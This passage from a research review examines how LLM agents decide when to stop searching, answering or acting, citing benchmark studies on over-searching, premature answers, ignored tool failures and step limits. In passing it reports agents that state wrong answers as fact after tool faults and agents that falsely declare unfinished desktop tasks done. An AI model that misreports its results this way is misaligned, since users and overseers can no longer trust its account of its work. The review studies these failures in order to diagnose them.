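| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 6,000 | 3,400 | 6 | 5,667 |

The second and third searches are over-searching because they add computation without producing more correct outcomes. But TPC also rises steeply with the first search, which did produce an extra correct outcome. A rise in TPC is therefore not enough to establish over-searching without also knowing how much computation each extra correct outcome takes and what that outcome is worth.

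The weights come from the prices of commercial models and search services, but the weight for searches looks too low. Xie and colleagues give prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens, but the weight treats it as equal to 500. A higher weight would make systems that search a lot look worse.

In one experiment, they gradually raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make:

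| Maximum searches | Correct outcomes | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Multiplying TPC by the share of correct outcomes gives the average cost per question. When the search limit rose from 3 to 19, this cost nearly doubled and accuracy didn't improve, which is clear over-searching. Up to a limit of three searches, each additional correct outcome cost the equivalent of about 70,000 generated tokens, which is less than a dollar even with the higher weight for searches.

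How much searching is justified depends on the task, and Xie and colleagues argue that no universal threshold exists. In casual conversation, users want a quick reply, so stopping early is fine. In medical diagnosis, a long search is justified if it makes an error less likely. Legal research requires exhaustive coverage, so the idea of over-searching hardly applies.

The experiment may overstate how much o4-mini searches when left to itself. In the main tests, which allowed ten searches, its TPC was only about 1,020. The model apparently searched much more in the experiment with rising limits, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

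### Questions that have no answer

For the main tests, Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions ask about unknown facts, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, and tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool.

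Access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share of correct abstentions fell from roughly 54% to 48%. Much of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Another language model judged the abstentions and agreed with a human on 84 of 100 responses, so a difference of 2.5 points is weak evidence of harm.

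The stronger finding is that models handled unanswerable questions badly with or without search. For most models, trying to answer an unanswerable question also used more resources than any other outcome, because the model kept searching first.

Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents indicated this, compared with less than 20% when none did. Part of this gap may arise because some questions are more obviously unanswerable than others. When the researchers added ten documents per question stating that it was unanswerable, correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool often ranked these documents too low.

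Changes to the prompt worked better. With examples of appropriate abstention in the prompt, the rate of correct abstention rose from 50% to 63%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

### Reasoning effort and poor search results

Xie and colleagues report that more reasoning makes over-searching worse. When o4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its TPC rose from 517 to 1,492 and its accuracy barely changed. But TPC counts reasoning tokens as well as searches, so the model may have written more between searches rather than searching more. *DeepStress* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it counts the searches, and it found that GPT-based agents searched much more at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

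Poor search results also lead to more searching. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text, average TPC for six models rose from 733 to 2,607. In *DeepStress*, GPT-based agents generally searched more as the documents got worse, but most specialised open-weight agents changed little.

An agent may need more searches when each one is less likely to succeed, so this extra effort isn't necessarily over-searching. With the noisy collection, the six models answered 70.1% of answerable questions correctly, almost as many as with Wikipedia and about ten percentage points more than without search.

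Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but its abstention rate stayed about the same or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones.

### Opening pages that look irrelevant

A search engine returns a short summary of each page, so an agent can often reject a page before opening it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that deep-research agents, which carry out long series of searches to answer complex questions, open pages even when the summaries are clearly irrelevant. They attribute this to "inertia bias", in which an agent becomes less objective about the results once it has written a query or a plan.

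To test this, they collected 245 cases in which three people independently judged that the results were irrelevant and that the right step was a new search. Each model saw the same task and results in two forms. In one, the history showed the model calling the search tool, and in the other, the results appeared as reference material from outside. Models made the wrong choice significantly more often when the search appeared to be their own.

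Because the results were identical, something about the history must have caused the difference. The cause may not be attachment to a query, since the query came from the dataset and the models hadn't chosen it. A model may instead open a page out of habit, because agents usually do so after they call a search tool. The experiment doesn't separate habit from distorted judgment.

Past effort affects some newer models more than others. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that have a series of dead ends in their histories with agents that have neutral searches instead. After just two dead ends, a Qwen model was much less likely to switch strategy. The other models showed a smaller drop or none. Distorted judgment can't explain every case either, because most agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* recognised useless results but kept searching.

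Zhang and colleagues then built an agent that judges search results without seeing its own history and checks each step of its reasoning separately before giving a final answer. The agent used 33% fewer tokens than the system it was based on, with competitive accuracy. This figure measures the effect of the whole design, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from opening fewer irrelevant pages.

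### Planning in place of acting

An agent can also waste effort without searching at all. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment. It took three forms:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
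- With rogue actions, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the results.
- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because it assumes that its solution works or that the task is impossible, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run and gave it a score from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the agent had solved the problem. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on 20 runs. The score doesn't measure loops. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that applies the same failed fix three times gets a 0, because it waits for feedback each time.

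Models with higher average overthinking scores solved fewer problems. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the share of problems solved of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and 16 for other models. These comparisons are between models, and a weaker model may overthink more but solve fewer problems for other reasons.

A second test compared runs by the same model, OpenAI's o1, which solved 21.0% of problems at low reasoning effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, the rate rose to 27.3%. The two runs together cost $800, not including the cost of having Claude read them. One run at high effort cost $1,400 and solved 29.1%.

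The score therefore helps identify the better run, but choosing that run doesn't make the agent overthink less. Some of the gain may come from rejecting runs that ended without a fix, since the judge was told to give those runs the highest score.

Overthinking in this sense is also different from reasoning at length. o1 scored slightly higher for overthinking at low effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4). The interface mattered more than the effort setting, because when the high-effort version could call tools in the format it was trained on, its overthinking score fell to 1.05 and it solved 47.7% of problems.

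OpenAI has since questioned the validity of SWE-bench Verified because its tests can reject correct solutions (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026, *DOGBENCH*). The behaviour itself has also appeared in newer models. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which GPT-5.4 wrote a long and correct plan for a web task, then ended the run after a few steps with an empty action. Of the 200 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven, and this happened in four of those seven.

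### Doubling the step limit

*Odysseys* is a benchmark of long web tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products across shops. Many are based on people's browsing histories. Each task has about six requirements, and an agent must meet all of them to solve it. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 44.5% of tasks and hitting the limit on 39% of tasks. Its most common failure was to keep gathering information without producing the document the user asked for.

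Many of these runs needed more steps, although they look like over-searching. With a limit of 200 steps, Opus solved 76.5% of tasks. Its score per step stayed about the same, so the additional steps were about as productive as the earlier ones.

Jang and colleagues also gave the longer limit to Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, on 76 hard tasks:

| Agent | Solved within 100 steps | Solved within 200 steps |
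|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 10% | 64.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Qwen solved one task in the first 100 steps and none in the next 100. It often switched between browser tabs without completing any part of the task. Only 10.5% of its runs reached the 200-step limit, so a higher limit could not have helped the rest.

A run that hits its limit may therefore be stuck or close to finishing. Opus had runs of both kinds. In one run, it was supposed to plan a birthday weekend in New York, but it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and used all 200 of its steps without writing the plan.

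### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured premature answers with a benchmark called SeekBench. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B and four search agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the search results in 28,493 runs, counting evidence as good if it was both clear and sufficient.

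An agent was overconfident if it answered without ever having found good evidence, and overcautious if it found good evidence but never answered:

| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| The same model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents trained with reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Search-R1, one of the trained agents | 22.6% | 18.7% |

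In an appendix, Shao and colleagues give a much higher figure for the trained agents, which they say answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. They don't reconcile this with the 35.3%. Both could be right if the higher figure covers only runs that ended in an answer, but then fewer than half of all runs would have produced one. Either way, training reduced premature answers, but they remained common. They were also usually wrong, since trained agents were right 8.4% of the time when they answered with no good evidence, compared with 31.6% when they had it.

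The labels are less reliable on questions with several hops because GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the results answered the agent's latest query, not the original question. In the Colorado orogeny example, a passage saying that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains would count as good evidence, although it doesn't give the elevation. An agent that stopped there would not count as overconfident, and one that ran out of steps while looking for the elevation would count as overcautious.

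Newer agents also stop too soon. Liu and colleagues had seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, update the documentation of software projects. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent had missed decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it had edited the first page that seemed relevant and left other affected pages out of date. Agents also made unnecessary edits. In the main test, GPT-5.5 proposed an edit in 25 of the 35 cases where the documentation needed none.

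### Both errors in the same model

One model can search too much on some questions and too little on others. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for both errors in two agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. When an agent searched at a step, they checked whether the model could have answered that part of the question without searching. When it didn't search, they checked whether what it wrote was correct.

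| Agent | Searches that were unnecessary | Steps without a search that contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34% |

The second column probably overstates under-searching, because some of the errors may be reasoning mistakes that a search would not have prevented. Still, both agents looked up things they already knew and made false statements about things they hadn't looked up.

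The likely reason is that an agent stops when it seems to have enough information, and it can misjudge this. The same agent can underestimate what it knows on one question and search needlessly, then overestimate what it knows on the next and answer too soon. In SeekBench, agents answered at about the same point in a run whether or not they had found good evidence.

Making such an agent more cautious reduces one error but increases the other. Search-R1 was the least overconfident of the SeekBench agents and the most overcautious. Reducing both errors requires a better estimate of what the agent knows. Wu and colleagues tried to improve this estimate by rewarding a correct answer only if the model had written its search queries with high confidence. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but unnecessary searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%.

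### Why average search counts hide both errors

Suppose that an agent faces five easy questions, which need one search each, and five hard ones, which need seven:

| | Searches needed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy question | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Each hard question | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Agent A stops at the right point every time. Agent B makes three needless searches on every easy question and stops three searches too soon on every hard one, but its average number of searches is also exactly right. A limit of three searches would reduce Agent B's needless searches on easy questions but leave it even further from an answer on hard ones.

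*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions designed to require long searches. Agents resolved many of these in only a few turns because they could already guess the answer from prior knowledge and only had to confirm it. These short runs largely disappeared on a new set of questions where prior knowledge was less useful. An average search count for BrowseComp therefore mixes quick confirmations with long investigations.

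Comparing averages between agents can be misleading too. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research tasks, agents that searched more did better, and GPT-5.1-search did poorly with fewer than two searches per question. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern among six agents on 830 difficult questions. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Both results can be true because an agent that searches only once or twice may miss essential evidence, while one that searches 33 times may be repeating searches that don't help.

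People had marked which documents contained relevant evidence, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues could see whether and when each run found it. Successful runs usually found the evidence early and stopped soon afterwards. Failed runs continued for much longer but found only part of it, or none. The long search didn't necessarily cause the failure, since an agent that hasn't found an answer has a reason to continue.

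They also estimated that a limit of 20 searches would keep at most 86% to 92% of an agent's correct answers, depending on the agent, and a limit of 40 at most 97% to 99.8%. These are upper bounds because the estimate assumes that an agent could answer as soon as it had found one key document, even if it needed several.

Some failures had little to do with how long the agent searched. In about half of Kimi K2.6's errors, the agent had already retrieved at least one document with enough information to work out the answer, but still answered incorrectly or not at all.

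## A controlled test of whether agents stop on the evidence

An agent that keeps using a broken search tool may not have noticed that the results are useless, or it may have noticed and kept searching. The record of a run rarely shows which, because it often omits the agent's judgment of each result. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues controlled when a search tool failed and measured the agents' judgments separately from their actions.

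### A search tool that fails on schedule

The agents answered HotpotQA questions in the ReAct format, with the same three actions: search, lookup and finish. Each question had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. An agent could take up to eight actions, and an unanswered question counted as wrong.

When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's knowledge base, with no error message. The test used six patterns. The tool always worked in one and always failed in another. In three more, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. In the last, it worked twice and then failed permanently. An agent would miss every recovery if it gave up at the first useless result, and would gain nothing by continuing to use a tool that stayed broken. The overall success rate is the average over all six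 patterns.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents. Four used the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and two used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The seventh was Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search. Sonnet 5 answered 100 questions and the others 300.

The researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the agent whether the last result was useful, to be answered with one word, USEFUL or USELESS. The exchange stayed out of the original conversation, so it could not influence the run. In most conditions, they asked after the runs had ended, by replaying the recordings.

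### Comparing agents at the same step

Success rates can't show why an agent stops. If a tool always fails, an agent that always answers at its sixth action gets the same score as one that answers then because the first five results were useless. A test has to vary the conditions to tell the two apart.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of history at the same step. In one, the agent has judged every result useless. In the other, it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The contrast between them is

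Δ = P(answer | every result judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

In this invented example, each agent has seen five results and is about to take its sixth action:

| How the agent decides | Answers after five useless results | Answers after useless, useful, then three useless | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at the sixth action | 100% | 100% | 0 |
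| Waits for the last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Tends to answer once it has found something | 10% | 30% | −0.2 |

A negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. But one would expect a positive Δ from an agent that gives up on a source because the source keeps returning useless results.

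The published values combine decisions after three, four, five and six results, so an agent that perfectly follows a rule of stopping after five useless results still scores well below 1. In simulations, an agent that stopped after three useless results in a row scored +1.00, one that stopped after five scored +0.38, and one that stopped after seven scored 0 because its threshold was outside the range. The researchers had originally planned a simpler measure that compared answering after four or five failed results with answering after one or two. They replaced it because a simulated agent that always answered at the sixth action, whatever the results, scored +0.50.

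### Correct judgments, few stops

All the agents with recorded judgments called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But when a paragraph with the necessary facts first appeared, four of the five agents in the main comparison called it useful 77–98% of the time, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time.

They rarely acted on these judgments. The table covers questions on which the tool always failed and the agent judged five results in a row useless:

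| Agent | Questions | Answered without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of such questions. In one run, Haiku labelled every result irrelevant and recalled at the sixth step that a person named Barlow was in a band. It kept searching until it ran out of actions, then answered correctly when the harness forced it to answer. Across all 284 questions, Haiku answered 114 correctly when forced to, but answered only one when it was not forced.

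Stopping would also have helped the three smallest models. Across four failure patterns, answering after the fifth useless judgment succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time.

An agent might recognise that its results are useless but still expect the next search to work. Zhang and colleagues used another copy of the conversation to ask the three smallest models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately. The estimates erred in different directions, and the models did not act on them. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

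These results count against the explanation in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that agents lose objectivity about their own searches. The agent's judgments were still accurate even though the copied conversation included its own searches.

A similar gap appears when models decide whether to call a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models' internal activity often correctly reflected whether they needed a tool, and that most errors arose in the step from that activity to the action. Schmied and colleagues also found a gap between models' knowledge and their actions in simple games, and they narrowed it with reinforcement learning.

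### What changed when the prompt said more

The original prompt did not mention the eight-action limit or the scoring, so an agent had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues added the missing information in stages. This table gives Δ for each version:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
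| Permission and a stated step limit | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and the five-result rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Stated step limit and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | – |

Letting the models answer from memory barely changed the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, whether or not the tool was going to recover. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions, and its success rate fell from 50% to 37%. When the tool never recovered, answering early raised its success rate from 1% to 20%.

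The next version added a stated limit, a countdown and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong. On a tool that always failed, Llama-3.1-8B then answered 215 of 300 questions instead of 4, and Qwen3-8B answered 235 instead of 8. Qwen2.5-7B's count rose only from 156 to 175. Depending on the model, 51–79% of these answers came at the last possible action. Qwen3-32B typically answered at the sixth action, but did so equally often whether or not it had found something useful earlier.

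When the prompt told agents to answer after five useless results in a row, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the rule, and only partly. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Losing count doesn't explain this, because Δ remained negative in another condition where the harness displayed the running count at every step and prompted the agent to weigh continuing against answering. Qwen2.5-7B's overall success still rose from 19% to 36%, because it now stopped early on all kinds of questions.

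The penalty was 0.05 points per search or lookup, against 1 point for a correct answer. The three smallest models still tended to wait until the last action to answer. Haiku responded much more, answering 98.5% of questions when the tool always failed. Its overall success rate on 200 questions was 66.3%, compared with 51.8% under the original prompt and 61.1% when the harness enforced the five-result rule. Formatting problems had spoiled about 4–5% of the earlier runs and almost none of these, which could account for much of the improvement over the enforced rule. Haiku's reluctance to answer under the original prompt was nevertheless largely a response to missing information. The penalty made it answer, but when it stopped still didn't depend on how long the tool had been failing.

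### A second search tool

So far, an agent that left a source had to give up on finding the answer. Zhang and colleagues changed this by adding a backup search that always worked, though the prompt described it as slower and more expensive.

When the main tool always failed, Qwen3-32B had switched away from it by the fourth action on 95% of questions, and Qwen3-8B on 73%. Both typically switched after one useless result. Δ for leaving the main tool was near zero or negative for both, which isn't a defect because leaving early is sensible when an alternative works. By the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 5% of questions correctly, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. Its success rate rose to 22% when the harness disabled the broken tool after five results had been judged useless.

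Other models also differ in how readily they switch. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model chose the designated substitute for a broken tool more than 77% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 45% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often retried the broken tool instead.

### Doubling the step limit

If useless results determined when an agent stopped, a later deadline would make little difference. Zhang and colleagues raised the stated limit from eight actions to sixteen and gave the agents a tool that always failed:

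| Agent | Median answering action | Tool calls per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% |

The three smallest models delayed their answers until the new deadline and made about twice as many calls for no clear gain. Waiting is a mistake only when each call carries a penalty, since otherwise a late answer scores as much as an early one. These models waited even when calls were penalized.

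Models can learn this kind of habit from their training examples. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. After ordinary training, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

### Letting the harness enforce the rule

In the enforced condition, the harness itself counted the results judged useless. After five in a row, it removed the search and lookup actions, so the agent could only answer. A useful result reset the count.

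| Agent | All six patterns, unaided | With the rule | Tool always fails, unaided | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 23.7% | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 47.4% | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 57.2% | 2.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | 59.8% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 65.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |

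Δ rose to between +0.33 and +0.40, but this was inevitable because the harness was applying the rule that Δ detects. The gains in success are more informative, as is the finding that doubling the limit left the median answering action unchanged.

A simple prompt stating a limit sometimes worked as well as the enforced rule, or better. Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.8% overall with the stated limit and 23.7% with the rule, while Qwen3-8B scored about the same either way. Qwen2.5-7B's main problem was answering too early, which a rule for ending searches can't correct. Combining the rule with the stated limit raised its score to 37.5%.

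The judgments helped, because the rule did 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points better than a version that counted equally frequent but randomly timed signals. But they didn't have to come from the model, since a simple program that marked a result as useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well.

The threshold of five failures was suitable for tools that recovered after three or fewer. When a tool recovered only after five, the harness forced an answer just before the search that would have worked. Qwen3-8B's success rate then fell from 41% to 20%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 43% to 29%.

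### Fresh questions and fact-checking

Zhang and colleagues had defined Δ after seeing some of their results, so they might have chosen a measure to fit the data. They therefore wrote down their predictions and tested them on 300 HotpotQA questions they had not used before. All 19 tests passed. Without intervention, Δ was between −0.09 and −0.03 for the four open-weight models, and the enforced rule raised overall success by 3.0 to 6.1 points. The researchers kept the predictions in their own records rather than an outside registry, so readers must rely on their account that the predictions came first.

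They also applied the rule, with the same settings, to 292 FEVER claims. Success rose by 12.9 to 20.1 points for the three smallest models. The gains were larger partly because the researchers had balanced the claims so that a random guess would be right half the time. Even with those odds, the agents answered after five useless judgments on at most 3% of claims, which makes their behaviour harder to justify.

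### Claude Sonnet 5 and reasoning models

Without added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence. It answered on 69 of the 100 questions where the tool always failed. Most of its step-by-step judgments were not saved, so Zhang and colleagues compared a tool that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start (95% interval 5 to 18).

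That is a sizeable effect, since the enforced rule changed this measure by 8 to 19 points in the open-weight models. But Sonnet 5 was far from reliable. With the rule active, the harness had to step in on 65 questions, and without the rule Sonnet 5 searched until it ran out of actions on 29 of them. With only 100 questions, the rule's overall gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance.

Written reasoning did not produce the same behaviour in Qwen3-32B. With its reasoning mode on, the model answered 97% of questions where the tool always failed, up from 11%. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions. Its Δ was +0.01, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.17, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. With a stated limit as well, the model showed some sign of following the evidence, but this result is based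 on few decisions.

Search-R1's training did not teach it to stop on the evidence either. It answered more often than most of the others, but no more often when the failure had lasted longer. Its judgments are hard to interpret because it also called 89% of real results useless.

### The value of a forced answer

The enforced rule improves scores only if the model already knows some answers. It probably does, because HotpotQA has been public since 2018 and draws on Wikipedia. A model asked about a company's private records would know few of the answers beforehand.

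The scoring also favours guessing, because a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. Haiku's 114 correct answers out of 284 are a clear gain here. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the 170 wrong answers would bring the total to −56, worse than not answering. In that case the harness should let the agent decline, as in the theoretical example of a search source that may have failed.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents working with files, databases and other tools. Depending on the agent, 6–26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. When faults returned partial data, up to 38% of runs ended this way, whereas agents mostly reported that they had failed after outright refusals.

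### More realistic failures

An unrelated paragraph is easy to recognise as useless. Zhang and colleagues also tried paragraphs on the right topic without the answer, and the correct pages with the key sentences removed. The four open-weight models called these useless 76–97% of the time. After five such judgments in a row, they answered 2–23% of questions, more often than with unrelated text.

Real tools can also return false information that looks correct. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and introduced one fault per run. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when they received an error message, but only 58.8% when they received a plausible wrong value. A rule that counts useless results won't stop an agent that accepts false results as correct. Agents also reported problems in 26.8%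 of cases where nothing was wrong.

Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than related models without a reasoning mode, but changed their next action more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes failures after which an agent should retry, switch to another tool or abstain. Controlled failures lowered performance in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points, so the difficulty extends beyond one artificial search tool.

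### Larger models on blocked coding tasks

Most of the detailed evidence on Δ comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of larger models. It added obstacles, such as making the source code read-only, to software repairs that an agent could normally complete. The eight models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

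For each obstacle, the researchers specified what an agent would have to observe to know that it needed outside help. With a read-only folder, for example, an agent had enough evidence once it saw an edit fail and then found that it could not change the permissions. When the obstacle was permanent, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. The agents could have stopped at any time by submitting their work as unverified.

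This supports the finding that agents continue after seeing enough evidence to stop, in a setting where they could not guess the answer. But the researchers decided what counted as sufficient evidence and did not ask the agents whether they judged it sufficient. Some agents may have seen the evidence without drawing the right conclusion.

Models also differed greatly in how long they continued. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never reached the step limit, although they still made 10 to 11 calls after the evidence was sufficient. Haiku and Kimi K2.5 often continued until they reached the limit.

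Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell to 17.5. The option to ask for help therefore changed these agents' behaviour much more than permission to answer from memory changed that of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. It also led to some premature stops. In nine runs with a temporary fault, Terra asked for help without writing any code, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls.

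## Tests of step limits, loop detectors and trained stopping

A prompt can change when an agent stops, but some models ignore it or respond by answering too early. Developers can instead have the harness end or redirect a run, or they can train the model to stop at a better point. Each of these remedies can cause new failures, often by ending runs that would have succeeded.

### Step limits

Hou and colleagues point out that a step limit stops a loop only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. The limit also does nothing until the agent reaches it, so an agent that gets stuck at step 5 with a limit of 50 still wastes 45 steps. A lower limit would reduce this waste but cut off more of the long runs that were going well.

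Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, tested different limits on agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The agents used open-weight models small enough to run locally, and they attempted 361 tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld. The success rates are averages of five trials:

| Agent | Limit of 50 steps | Limit of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 35.3% | 35.4% |
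| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 27.2% | 26.1% |

Doubling the limit made no clear difference, since the standard deviation between trials was 0.7 to 2.2 points. The extra steps mainly changed how runs failed. At a limit of 15 steps, some runs failed because they ran out of steps. At higher limits, most failures were loops or false completions, in which the agent declares an unfinished task done.

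Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, solved far more long web tasks when its step limit doubled. A suitable limit therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. Developers can find it only by checking how many runs still succeed at each length.

Telling an agent its budget helped some models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues but led others to wait for the deadline, so it is not a reliable alternative.

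### Detecting repeated calls

A duplicate detector can act long before the step limit. The harness computes a hash of each action, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the text is the same. It declares a loop at step t if

h(aₜ) = h(aₜ₋ₖ) for some k between 1 and W

where W is the number of earlier steps it remembers. Many detectors wait for several repeats before they respond.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a 2026 coding agent with a loop detector. The detector hashes the tool name and arguments of each call, keeps the 20 most recent hashes and catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added it after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their earlier safeguards counted uses of the same kind of tool, whatever the arguments, and reacted much later.

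Suppose a detector flags a call the third time it appears among the last 20. It would handle four typical cases as follows:

| Case | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical call | Read the same missing file | Correctly flagged at the third call |
| Alternation | Open page A, page B, A, B, A | Correctly flagged at the fifth call |
| Reworded query | "High Plains elevation", "elevation of the High Plains", "High Plains altitude" | Missed |
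| Polling | Ask whether a build has finished | False alarm at the third call |

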